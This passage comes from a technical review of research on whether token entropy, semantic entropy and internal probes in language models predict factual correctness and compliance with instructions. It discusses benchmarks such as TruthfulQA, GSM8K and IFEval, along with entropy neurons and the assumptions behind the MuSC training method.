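| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.588 | 6 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by character overlap | 0.548 | 11 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by embeddings | 0.542 | 11 |

The difference between token entropy and the agreement score was not statistically significant. On a subset of 200 questions, grouping the answers with a model that checks whether one implies another scored 0.511, with an interval from 0.419 to 0.594. A small language model labeled the answers as right or wrong, and its labels matched TruthfulQA's reference answers only moderately well. In other runs in the paper, with different labels or settings, token entropy scored as low as 0.49 on the whole benchmark.

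The average also combines categories with opposite results. Liu sorted 24 of the benchmark's categories into 12 where entropy worked, with an AUROC of 0.658, and 12 where lower entropy tended to accompany wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.395. Sorting categories by their results exaggerates the gap, but the pattern makes sense for questions about misconceptions, because a model that has learned a popular error can produce it with lower entropy than an obscure fact.

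Semantic entropy does better where answers vary more, but neither kind of entropy is better in every case. With Mistral-7B-Instruct and a limit of 200 tokens, semantic entropy scored 0.639 on 200 TruthfulQA questions. Liu also notes that SINdex, a refinement of semantic entropy, scored between 0.82 and 0.94 in its original tests with Llama-2 and Mistral models on other question sets, but only 0.451 on TruthfulQA.

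In Liu's test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B answered 84.4% of 500 questions correctly. The highest token entropy in an answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.724, and the average token entropy with 0.706. Accuracy was 93.2% on the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. This is one of the stronger results for entropy, but the number of tokens in the answer was a better predictor. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.849, and selecting half of the questions by length instead gave an accuracy of 96.0%. Adding entropy to length improved the AUROC by only 0.002. On TruthfulQA, however, length was close to useless for predicting correctness.

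### What post-training does to calibration

Liu compared Qwen3-14B before and after post-training on 200 TruthfulQA questions, sampling ten answers to each. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group rose from 1.0% before post-training to 28.5% after, and the average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58. Short answers inflate this share. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens reduced it from 32% to 8% for the post-trained model. The share also varies widely between models, and was 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

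Token entropy also falls, though less sharply. Liu measured a Mistral model at its published training stages and found an average entropy of 1.175 nats after pretraining, 1.055 after instruction tuning and 0.776 after DPO. A response can therefore have low entropy because of how the model was trained, without being any better than a high-entropy response from an earlier stage.

DPO may also damage calibration, because its objective doesn't push the model towards calibrated probabilities the way Nakkiran and colleagues say the pretraining loss does. That would fit their finding that post-trained models were less reliably calibrated.

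Too much ordinary training can have a similar effect. Fomicheva and colleagues trained their Estonian system for 60 passes through its data and found that translation quality levelled off while the link between probability and quality kept weakening. Once a model predicts most training examples correctly, it can reduce its loss further just by becoming more confident.

Post-training can make a model overconfident without changing how its confidence ranks answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.6 and 80% of the time when it is 0.8. If post-training raises those confidences to 0.95 and 0.99 while accuracy stays the same, the model becomes badly overconfident, but the more accurate group of answers still ranks higher, so the AUROC doesn't change.

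This kind of miscalibration can be corrected. Liu divided the TruthfulQA answers into ten bands by confidence, calculated from entropy, and found an average gap of 0.182 between confidence and accuracy. Fitting a simple curve from entropy to observed accuracy reduced the gap to 0.021. The scores then matched more closely how often the model was right, but they were no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones because the curve preserves the order of the answers.

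Liu's comparison of the pretrained and post-trained models covers only the variety of their answers. It doesn't include the AUROC of entropy for each version, so it doesn't show whether post-training makes entropy a better or worse predictor of correctness.

### Does the signal exist only in reasoning models?

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, argue that post-training creates the signal if it includes the kind of reinforcement learning used for reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They averaged token entropy over a model's first attempt at each problem and compared right attempts with wrong ones. They tested Qwen3-30B and two versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

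They report the differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two average entropies divided by their standard deviation. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it converts to AUROC as follows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, $d$ ranged from 0.66 to 1.95, or AUROCs of roughly 0.68 to 0.92. For Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which the paper describes as lacking this reinforcement learning, $d$ on GPQA Diamond was 0.19, or an AUROC of about 0.55, and was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that this kind of confidence emerges from advanced post-training and is absent from standard instruction-tuned and pretrained models.

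The evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. The contrast comes from one model and 198 questions, too few to rule out a small effect. Llama also differs from the other models in maker, size and training data, any of which could affect the result. The largest effects come from AIME, which has only 30 problems a year. GPT-OSS 120B solved 86% of the 2024 problems on the first attempt, so its result there depends on about four wrong answers.

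There are counterexamples in other studies. Sychev and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen 72B, which is not a reasoning model. Villani and colleagues tested ten models, none of them reasoning models, and their entropy score worked as well as methods that need more computation. Liu's result on GSM8K is less useful because Qwen3-14B belongs to a family trained for reasoning. The claim might still hold for long answers to difficult problems.

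### Hard questions and wrong answers

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, asked five reasoning models the same AIME and GPQA Diamond questions many times. This let them separate how well entropy identifies the questions a model is likely to get wrong from how well it identifies the wrong answers among several to the same question. A single AUROC combines these two abilities.

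An example from their paper shows how much the AUROC across questions can differ from the AUROC within one question. A model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard one ten times and gets one right. Suppose entropy is the same low value for every answer to the easy question and the same high value for every answer to the hard one. Across all twenty answers, the AUROC is 0.9. Within either question it is 0.5, because right and wrong answers have the same entropy.

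The real results followed this pattern. Zhou and colleagues calculated entropy from the 20 most likely tokens at each position and averaged it over the response:

| Model | AUROC across all responses | AUROC among responses to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.736 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.737 | 0.502 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.833 | 0.666 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.588 | 0.482 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.639 | 0.510 |
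| Average | 0.707 | 0.532 |

About 99% of the right-wrong pairs in the first column come from different questions, so the figure mostly measures question difficulty. For four of the five models, entropy was hardly better than chance at distinguishing a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

Other results in this section come from comparing outputs for different sentences or questions. Fomicheva and colleagues scored one translation per sentence, and for token entropy, Sychev and colleagues and Liu scored one answer per question. Sharma and Chopra compared first attempts at different problems. Entropy could do well in all of these comparisons merely by tracking how hard a sentence or question was. Preference training compares two responses to the same prompt, so the second column is much closer to what a method like MuSC needs, although it covers whole responses to mathematics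 and science questions, not single tokens.

The probabilities contain somewhat more information than entropy captures. Zhou and colleagues also measured the gap between the logits of the most likely token and the twentieth. Among answers to the same question, this gap had an AUROC of 0.615 when averaged over the whole response and 0.633 when averaged over only the tokens of the final answer. The opening of a response was informative about the question's difficulty but almost useless for distinguishing between answers to the same question.

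Their system, which applies both findings, uses the first 1,000 tokens of each response to decide how many responses a question needs, and the last 500 to weight each response's vote. It saves tokens by recognizing easy questions, which is what confidence signals do best. Compared with a simple majority vote over 256 responses, it generated 82% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%.

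### A right answer can still break the instruction

If a user had banned the word "Paris", as in Rana's experiments, a test of factual correctness would still count a confident "Paris" as a success for entropy.

Entropy could predict correctness perfectly without predicting whether an answer follows constraints unrelated to the facts. For example, a model might answer 100 questions that the user wants answered in French. Half of the answers are right, and every right answer has lower entropy than every wrong one, so the AUROC for correctness is 1. If half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are in French, and language is unrelated to entropy within either group, the AUROC for following the language constraint is 0.5.

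Semantic entropy is even less suited to checking such constraints, because it is designed to ignore differences that don't affect meaning. A forty-word answer and a sixty-word answer belong to the same group if they state the same fact, even when the user set a limit of fifty words.

The benchmarks also remove much of the evidence about whether entropy tracks instruction-following. On GSM8K, Liu's test checked only whether the final number matched. Sychev and colleagues discarded answers in the wrong format, which affected fewer than 5% of the questions. Discarding these answers was sensible for measuring knowledge, but they were the cases in which a model had failed to follow the instruction. To find out whether entropy would have flagged them, researchers need labels that record whether each constraint was met.

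## Entropy tested on whether instructions were followed

Testing entropy directly requires responses labeled for compliance, and IFEval makes these labels easy to produce. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary task with one or more constraints, such as a maximum number of words, drawn from 25 types that a program can check. Researchers can use the program's results to calculate an uncertainty score's AUROC for compliance. The program doesn't check whether the content is true or useful, so these labels measure instruction fit much more closely than the correctness labels used with mathematics and trivia questions.

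### Uncertainty scores against compliance labels

Heo and colleagues built on IFEval to run what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of uncertainty estimates in instruction-following. They tested two Llama 2 chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, all of modest size. Some of their scores came from token probabilities, including perplexity and average token entropy. Others came from asking the model to judge its own answer, for example by stating how confident it was that the answer followed the instruction. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts compliance from the network's internal activations.

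The entropy formula they print uses only the probability of the token that was produced, whereas next-token entropy is computed over the whole vocabulary. This may just be loose notation. But if their code follows the formula literally, a token with a probability of 0.97 contributes 0.03 nats and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 0.05, so a near-certain token and a very surprising one get almost the same score. A poor result for that score would be weaker evidence against true next-token entropy.

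Heo and colleagues also found that existing benchmarks mix uncertainty about compliance with other factors, including the length of the answer. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.9. A 100-token answer then has a total probability of about 0.00003, and a 200-token answer has one of about 0.0000000007. If the user set a maximum length, the total probability will seem to detect violations when it only detects long answers. If the user set a minimum length, answers that comply will score lower than answers that are too short.

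Another confound is the quality of the answer. When a request is too hard for a model, its answer may be muddled and also violate a constraint. High entropy could then reflect the muddle but still appear to predict the violation. Models may also make different kinds of mistakes. If one model's answers miss a constraint completely while another's narrowly miss it, comparing their AUROCs partly measures how obvious each model's errors were.

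To deal with these problems, Heo and colleagues made two versions of the benchmark. In the Controlled version, GPT-4 wrote both the compliant and the non-compliant answers. This let the researchers limit differences in length and quality and give every model the same text to assess. Its easy half contains clear violations, and its hard half contains subtle ones. The Realistic version uses answers that the tested models wrote themselves.

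The models' judgments of their own answers did better on clear violations than scores based on token probabilities, which include entropy. The probe gave a more reliable signal on both clear violations and the Realistic answers. Every method, including the probe, performed poorly on subtle violations.

In the Controlled version, a small model assesses GPT-4's text, which it might never have generated itself, so its entropy partly reflects how unfamiliar the text is. This is less of a drawback for judging MuSC, because MuSC also computes entropy over a response under an instruction that didn't produce it. The scores did worst on subtle violations, and this matters more for MuSC because preference training on instructions with several constraints often has to distinguish an answer that meets all of them from one that misses a single constraint.

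### What the probe picks up

A probe that predicts compliance might be detecting that the model has understood the constraint, that the task is easy, or just that the prompt resembles others where the model complied. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which. The prompts in IFEval differ in both task and constraint, which makes the two hard to separate, so the researchers built a simpler set that pairs the same 100 tasks with each of five types of instruction.

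They trained linear probes on the network's internal state and found a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the network's activations, that predicted whether the answer would comply. Prompts with a higher value of that sum were more likely to lead to compliant answers. The direction generalized to tasks that weren't in the probe's training data but not to new types of instruction, so a probe trained on some kinds of constraint can't be trusted on another kind.

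The direction correlates with success and also affects what the model writes. When Heo and colleagues shifted the model's internal state along it, compliance rose more than it did after random shifts, and the quality of the answers didn't drop.

They then varied the prompts to find out which changes moved the internal state along the direction. The direction was more closely related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. This part of the study used only 20 prompts of one instruction type on two models, so the result is tentative. If it holds up, the probe mostly detects whether a request is worded in a way the model handles well. That would be useful for rewriting prompts, but it would not show whether a particular word in the answer satisfies a particular constraint.

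### Small changes to the instruction

If phrasing matters that much, a model should sometimes follow an instruction in one wording and fail in another. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 46 models in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. For each of IFEval's 541 prompts, they produced nine variants, which they call cousin prompts. Three reword the original, three add a compatible constraint that isn't scored, and three either change a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or move the same constraint to a different task.

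A model passes a set only if it succeeds on every prompt in it. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of sets each one passed. Each of the three middle columns covers the original prompt and three cousins.

| Model | Original prompt alone | With rewordings | With added constraints | With changed details | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
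| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Even rewording a prompt without changing what the user wanted lowered GPT-5's score by more than five points. Still, the failures are far from random. If Qwen3-0.6B had an independent 58% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten in a family only about 0.4% of the time, but it did so 22.2% of the time. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 66%, while the actual figure was 78.4%. Some families of prompts are easy for a model and others are hard, so an AUROC calculated across families can partly measure difficulty, as it did for mathematics and science questions.

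Dong and colleagues also tried to predict failures before the model had written anything. For each of two models, they drew 1,200 prompts at random, half of which the model had followed, and tested three predictors. The first was the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 9, that it would follow the prompt. The second was the perplexity of the prompt, which is low when the wording is familiar to the model. The third was a linear probe on the internal state at the last token of the prompt.

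| Predictor | AUROC for Qwen3-8B | AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Probe on the internal state | 0.757 | 0.759 |

With 600 prompts in each group, a useless predictor would usually score between about 0.47 and 0.53. Both perplexity results are within that range, and stated confidence is only slightly outside it for one of the models. So a familiar prompt is no more likely to be followed than an unfamiliar one. This is a little surprising given the companion study's finding about phrasing. If both results are right, the wordings that help a model comply are not simply the ones it predicts best.

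The probe is clearly better than chance, but it isn't accurate. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.757 corresponds to classifying about 69% of a balanced sample correctly. Even that may be optimistic, because Dong and colleagues report the network layer that scored best on the validation prompts, and choosing a score this way tends to inflate it a little. The probe's 400 training prompts did not overlap with the validation prompts, but different prompts can still be similar, and all of them use the same 25 types of constraint. The companion study's probes failed on new types of instruction, so the 0.757 probably wouldn't hold for a constraint outside IFEval.

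None of these predictors is next-token entropy. Prompt perplexity is computed over the user's words, whereas MuSC measures entropy at positions in the response. The near-chance result is therefore evidence against the general idea that a model's fluency with a text predicts compliance, but it does not directly test entropy during generation.

In a more closely related experiment, Dong and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1, instead of always taking the most likely token, and used a program to check whether at least one response met the constraints. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B overtook Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had the best score of any open model when each model gave one answer. The gains levelled off at around 12 samples. So for many prompts, the small models could produce a compliant answer but missed it when they took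 the most likely token at every step. This extends Rana's result with banned words, which concerned a single position, to ordinary constraints in full-length answers.

Those samples would also make a better test of entropy than any of the comparisons above, because they include compliant and noncompliant responses to the same prompt, with identical task, wording and difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues made this kind of comparison for right and wrong answers, entropy's performance fell to near chance for most models. Dong and colleagues used a program to pick the compliant sample, so their results don't show whether entropy could have picked it.

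### An earlier approach through a reward model

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2024) considered it often impractical to measure a sentence's uncertainty by adding up the uncertainties of its tokens. In *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation*, they trained a separate reward model on 432,750 preference comparisons and used it as a proxy, instead of taking the uncertainty signal from the chat model's own probabilities.

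The reward model gives each response a score $R$, and the probability that the chosen response $c$ is better than the rejected response $r$ is

$$P(c \succ r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_c - R_r)}}$$

With only two outcomes, the entropy peaks at $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, when the two scores are equal. It falls to about 0.37 nats when they differ by 2. Lee and colleagues ran the reward model with dropout to get a range of scores for each response. This let them separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty about which response is better.

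Low entropy in this method means that the reward model is confident about which of two finished responses people would prefer, not that the chat model was confident about each word. The labels are also preferences, not checks of each constraint. Length is a factor here too. The responses with the lowest uncertainty were often long, and Lee and colleagues note that longer responses tend to get higher rewards, which would be a problem for a user who asked for fifty words.

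### Why a score for a whole response cannot validate a claim about tokens

Heo and colleagues labeled whole responses, as did Dong and colleagues. MuSC assigns a weight to each token, so it needs evidence about individual tokens. Even if average entropy predicted compliance, entropy would not have to be higher at the tokens that break the constraint.

Suppose an instruction bans a word and a model writes two ten-token responses. The compliant response has an entropy of 0.2 nats at every position. The other has 0.5 nats at nine positions and 0.1 at the tenth, where the banned word appears. The averages are 0.20 and 0.46 nats, so average entropy ranks the two responses correctly, with an AUROC of 1. But the banned word has the lowest entropy of all twenty tokens, so a method that treats low entropy as a sign of compliance would rank it as the most compliant token, and the AUROC for tokens is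 0.

Entropy can also identify a bad token when average entropy can't separate the responses. Suppose the compliant response has 0.3 nats at every position, while the other has 0.2 nats at nine positions and 1.2 at the banned word. Both responses average 0.3 nats, but only the banned word has high entropy. The weak results for whole responses therefore leave MuSC's assumption about tokens untested, though they remove one kind of support it might have had.

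Length constraints cause a different difficulty, because they don't apply to any single token. Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B's success was very sensitive to the number, and a change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. The same tokens can also be labeled differently after such a change, since a 605-word response breaks the first limit but meets the second.

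### The test that would settle it

Testing the claim requires responses in which people have marked, separately for each constraint, the tokens that satisfy it and the tokens that break it. If a response to the earlier instruction about Lisbon begins "Lisbonne est une belle ville", the last word satisfies the requirement to write in French and breaks the ban on *ville*. A single entropy value at that position can't indicate both, so a fair test would follow MuSC and compare entropy with and without one constraint at a time. Three constraints would require four runs over the same text, one with the full instruction and three that each leave out one constraint.

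Most tokens would get no mark. "Est" has no bearing on the ban, and the second half of a long word usually has almost no entropy because the first half determines it. Counting such tokens as successes would make entropy seem to work very well, even though they don't test whether it tracks instruction-following. The comparison should cover only marked tokens, preferably within the same response or between responses to the same prompt, so that easy prompts can't inflate the result.

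The annotators would also have to decide where a violation begins. After "une belle", the word *ville* may be almost inevitable, and the model could have avoided it more easily two words earlier. High entropy at "belle" might be a useful warning even if entropy at *ville* is very low. Marking the earlier choice as well as the forbidden word would show whether entropy predicts a violation before it occurs. This claim differs from MuSC's but is possibly more plausible.

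Even with a good AUROC, most flagged tokens could be fine, because violations are rare. Suppose 10 tokens in 1,000 break a constraint, and an entropy threshold catches 6 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 990. It then flags 105 tokens, 99 of which are fine. This could add serious noise to a training method that changes the weight of every flagged token.

Neither Heo and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues ran such a test. Rana's experiment comes closest, because the answer is a single word and a label for the response is almost a label for the token, but Rana measured the forbidden word's probability, not the entropy. A first version of the test could do without annotators. The program that checks for a banned word already has to find it in the text, so it could also record the position. Anyone with the model's output probabilities could then calculate the entropy there and compare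 it with the entropy at the same point in responses that avoided the word.

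## Which tokens have low entropy, and what inside the network sets it

That test would need a baseline for entropy, because 0.01 nats at a banned word means little if most other words have the same value. Wang and colleagues found that 50.64% of the positions in their Qwen3-8B responses were below 0.01 nats in mathematical reasoning. At that value the most likely token has a probability of at least 99%, so the text could continue in practically only one way at half of the positions.

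### Word endings and turning points

Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy over all occurrences of each token that appeared more than 100 times. The 100 tokens with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The 100 with the highest included connectives such as "however", "because" and "thus", and words that open a step in a derivation, such as "suppose" and "define". They call these high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can branch at them.

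They then tested whether the forks matter for getting the answer right. While the model solved AIME problems, they used one temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats, the threshold for the top fifth, and another everywhere else. They varied one temperature while keeping the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions hurt scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense, and gave much worse scores than raising it at the high-entropy positions.

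The nonsense supports the assumption behind MuSC, because it shows that the likely token at a low-entropy position is usually the right one and that an unlikely one does damage. But the right token there mostly just continues a word or formula. At the forks, making the distribution more concentrated made the answers worse, the opposite of what we would expect if concentration were a sign of quality.

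Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HTPO*, repeated the word analysis on other problems. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 mathematics questions, more than a million tokens in total, and found the same division between connectives and completions, although some connectives also had low entropy. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the choice of problems, but it could still differ in other models, since both analyses used Qwen3-8B.

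Yao and colleagues also report that the high-entropy tokens had higher entropy in wrong responses than in right ones, but they base this on heat maps of individual responses and give no figures. The larger comparison by Zhou and colleagues is better evidence. In that comparison, the average entropy of Qwen3-8B could not be used to tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

### Training on the high-entropy fifth

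Wang and colleagues' main experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of incorrect solutions less likely. Ordinarily the model is updated on every token, but Wang and colleagues used only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch.

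| Pretrained model | Six benchmarks, all tokens | Six benchmarks, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | 45.63 | 56.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | 38.13 | 42.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | 25.42 | 26.25 |

The figures are percentages of problems solved, averaged over 16 attempts at each. Leaving out four fifths of the tokens did not harm the smallest model and helped the larger ones. The eleven-point gain on AIME 2025 is only about three problems out of 30, so the averages over six benchmarks are more reliable. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, its performance fell substantially.

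Wang and colleagues suggest that exploration explains the result. Training on the high-entropy fifth kept the model's overall entropy higher, so it continued to try different solutions. Its responses also became longer, rising from about 5,850 to 7,230 tokens on average for the 32B model. A trial with Llama-3.1-8B had a similar result, but the team considers it less convincing because both versions scored so low.

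The experiment uses entropy only to select which tokens to train on, so it doesn't show that high entropy is a sign of a good token. A "however" that leads to the right answer can have the same entropy as one that leads to a wrong answer, and distinguishing them requires the program that checks the answer. Still, the result counts against treating low-entropy tokens as the valuable ones. When one token already has 99% of the probability, training on a right solution can change almost nothing.

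### Grammar, fixed phrases, format and earlier text

Wang and colleagues attribute the many near-zero values to pretraining and the demands of fluent language. Most tokens have to follow linguistic patterns that the model has memorized, and only a few were uncertain in the training text. One of their measurements supports this. They took responses from Qwen3-14B after more than a thousand steps of reinforcement learning towards right answers, and compared which positions were in the top fifth by entropy for the trained model and for the pretrained one. The two models agreed on 86.67% of these positions, where chance would give 20%, so the training had done little to change where the uncertainty was.

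Low entropy can therefore be read as instruction fit only after ruling out fluency. Suppose a user asks for a casual email with no formal sign-off, and the model ends it with "Yours sincerely". Grammar and habit leave only a few options after "Yours", so the entropy at "sincerely" is probably low. If the tokenizer splits "sincerely" into two tokens, the entropy at the second will be almost zero. The line break and the sender's name then follow from the format of a letter. Most of the tokens that break the instruction are predictable, and the main uncertainty came before "Yours", when the model could still have written "Cheers".

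Earlier text can have this effect over a much longer stretch. If a reply begins in English despite a request for French, the next word will probably be English too. Each further sentence gives the model more English to continue and leaves the request further back. Entropy may be low throughout the reply, even though every word breaks the instruction.

Some of this cancels in MuSC's entropy ratio, since the grammar of a sentence is the same under both versions of an instruction. But the ratio is unreliable where entropy is almost zero, as it was at half the positions in Wang and colleagues' traces. Ordinary chat replies may have fewer such positions. The ratio also can't cancel a difference that the constraint creates. If a user asks for JSON, a data format full of fixed punctuation, the brackets and quotation marks should be easy to predict even when the values between them are wrong.

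### Stories have higher entropy than code

Next-token entropy depends heavily on the type of text. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) compared four tasks using the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models, sampling 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task. They presented the paper, *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, at ICML 2026 under the title *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*.

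One of their measures is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so its logarithm gives the average in nats. These are the averages for the instruction-tuned versions:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Sentence completion | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Stories | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.80 |

Gemma's stories had about twenty times the entropy of its programs. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, while a program that has opened a bracket must close it, so the higher entropy doesn't mean that the stories fitted their prompts twenty times worse.

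The gap can also mislead within a single task. Suppose prose averages 0.80 nats and code 0.04, and a user asks for an explanation without any code. An all-prose reply follows the instruction and averages 0.80 nats, while a reply of equal length that is half code averages only 0.42 despite breaking the instruction.

Stylistic instructions might have a similar effect. A request for a poem without clichés rules out some of the most predictable phrases, so a compliant poem could well have higher entropy than a hackneyed one. Cheng and colleagues' results make this plausible but don't test it, because they did not label whether each response met its prompt's requirements.

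To examine what the entropy in these responses consists of, they turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of responses to the same prompt. In a regression that controlled for task, prompt, model family and length, diversity rose with entropy in both kinds of model, but more steeply in instruction-tuned models (a slope of 2.01 on a log-odds scale) than in pretrained ones (0.69).

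Suppose diversity starts at 0.2 on its scale from 0 to 1. By those slopes, if entropy rises by one standard deviation, diversity rises to about 0.33 in a pretrained model and 0.65 in an instruction-tuned one. A standard deviation is probably a big step for an instruction-tuned model, because these models' entropies lie closer together. Even so, higher entropy is more closely tied to varied content in an instruction-tuned model than in a pretrained one. Penalizing it could discourage the variety that someone asking for a story may want.

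The comparison with pretrained models also gives some evidence that lower entropy can accompany better instruction-following. The pretrained versions had higher entropy per token on every task, and when given a story prompt, they often continued its text instead of doing what it asked. But this is a difference between models at different stages of training, whereas preference training requires choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

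Response length complicates that choice. Among responses to the same coding prompt, Qwen's longer ones tended to have lower entropy per token before instruction tuning (the correlation between length and entropy was −0.41) and higher entropy after it (0.61). The correlation rose after tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The exception was Llama on sentence completion, where it fell slightly, from −0.26 to −0.29.

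This is the confound with length that Heo and colleagues described, and its direction can vary. If the user sets a maximum length, lower entropy would seem to indicate compliance in Qwen's code, where shorter responses tend to have lower entropy, but it would indicate noncompliance in Llama's sentence completions.

### Neurons that change entropy and keep the ranking

Entropy can also change without affecting which tokens the model favours. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a small group of neurons that have this effect. Earlier researchers had found these neurons and named them entropy neurons, but how they worked was unclear.

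A transformer, the type of network behind these models, keeps a vector of numbers for each position and adds to it at every layer. After the last layer, layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the vector has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. About a dozen directions in that 768-dimensional space have almost no effect on any logit.

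Entropy neurons sit in the last layer and write almost entirely in those directions. What they add is nearly invisible to the unembedding matrix, but it makes the whole vector larger. If the standard deviation grows from $s$ to $s'$, layer normalization divides everything by the larger number. Apart from a constant term, every logit $z_j$ then shrinks by the same factor:

$$z'_j \approx \frac{s}{s'}\,z_j$$

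This has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to $s'/s$. Doubling the standard deviation therefore raises the entropy in the four-token example from 0.17 to 0.80 nats, just as doubling the temperature did, and keeps the tokens in the same order.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons in GPT-2 Small by setting each neuron's activation to its average value. They measured how much each ablation changed the model's loss on 25,600 tokens of web text, then repeated the measurement while holding the divisor in layer normalization constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the ablation's effect, in some cases leaving only a small fraction.

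Ablating last-layer neurons in LLaMA2 7B over 4,000 tokens revealed a group that changed next-token entropy while barely affecting which token was most likely. Results for the Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma models were broadly similar.

These neurons seem to limit the loss from confident mistakes. Neurons that lowered confidence made predictions worse where the model was right and better where it was wrong. When a passage began to repeat earlier text, entropy neurons raised the entropy of the model's predictions, which reduces the loss if the repetition stops.

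Stolfo and colleagues also found what they call token frequency neurons. These raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the model's distribution towards or away from the token frequencies. In Pythia 410M, entropy tended to be higher when the distribution was closer to those frequencies. Entropy therefore depends partly on how much the model relies on token frequency.

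Doubling the divisor can raise entropy by the same amount whether compliance rises or falls. If a model asked for a fruit without the letter e gives "apple" a probability of 0.9 and "kiwi" 0.1, doubling the divisor changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. Entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.56 nats, and compliance rises from 10% to 25%. If "kiwi" starts with 0.9 instead, entropy rises by the same amount, but compliance falls from 90% to 75%.

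An entropy neuron might still respond to an instruction, since its activation depends on the preceding text. Stolfo and colleagues studied web text and repeated sequences, so their results don't show whether adding a constraint activates these neurons. If it does, MuSC's ratio could change a lot while the ranking of tokens stays the same. In the four-token example, the ratio would be about 4.8 before MuSC caps it at 2.

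### One number for several kinds of uncertainty

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, looked for uncertainty in the network's internal state, before the final layer reduces that state to a distribution. They used 16 datasets of questions about facts, common sense, science, mathematics and code. For each, they trained linear probes to predict whether the model's answer would be right, much as Heo and colleagues did for compliance.

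Most probes did better than chance on new questions from their own dataset, but a probe trained on one dataset was usually close to chance on another. The directions the probes found were also nearly at right angles to one another. The exception was the three sets of mathematical word problems, where a probe trained on any one of them worked on the other two. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model learns several distinct types of uncertainty.

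The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and a probe trained on limited data contains some noise. The failure to transfer is more persuasive, but Cohen and colleagues measured it by accuracy, which also drops when a probe's cut-off is wrong for the new dataset. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, would have shown whether the probe's ranking failed too.

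Instruction tuning made the internal signal clearer on balance. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were more accurate than those on the pretrained version for 11 of the 16 datasets and less accurate for the other five. The largest gain was on a set of arithmetic problems, where accuracy rose from 66.7% to 88.5%.

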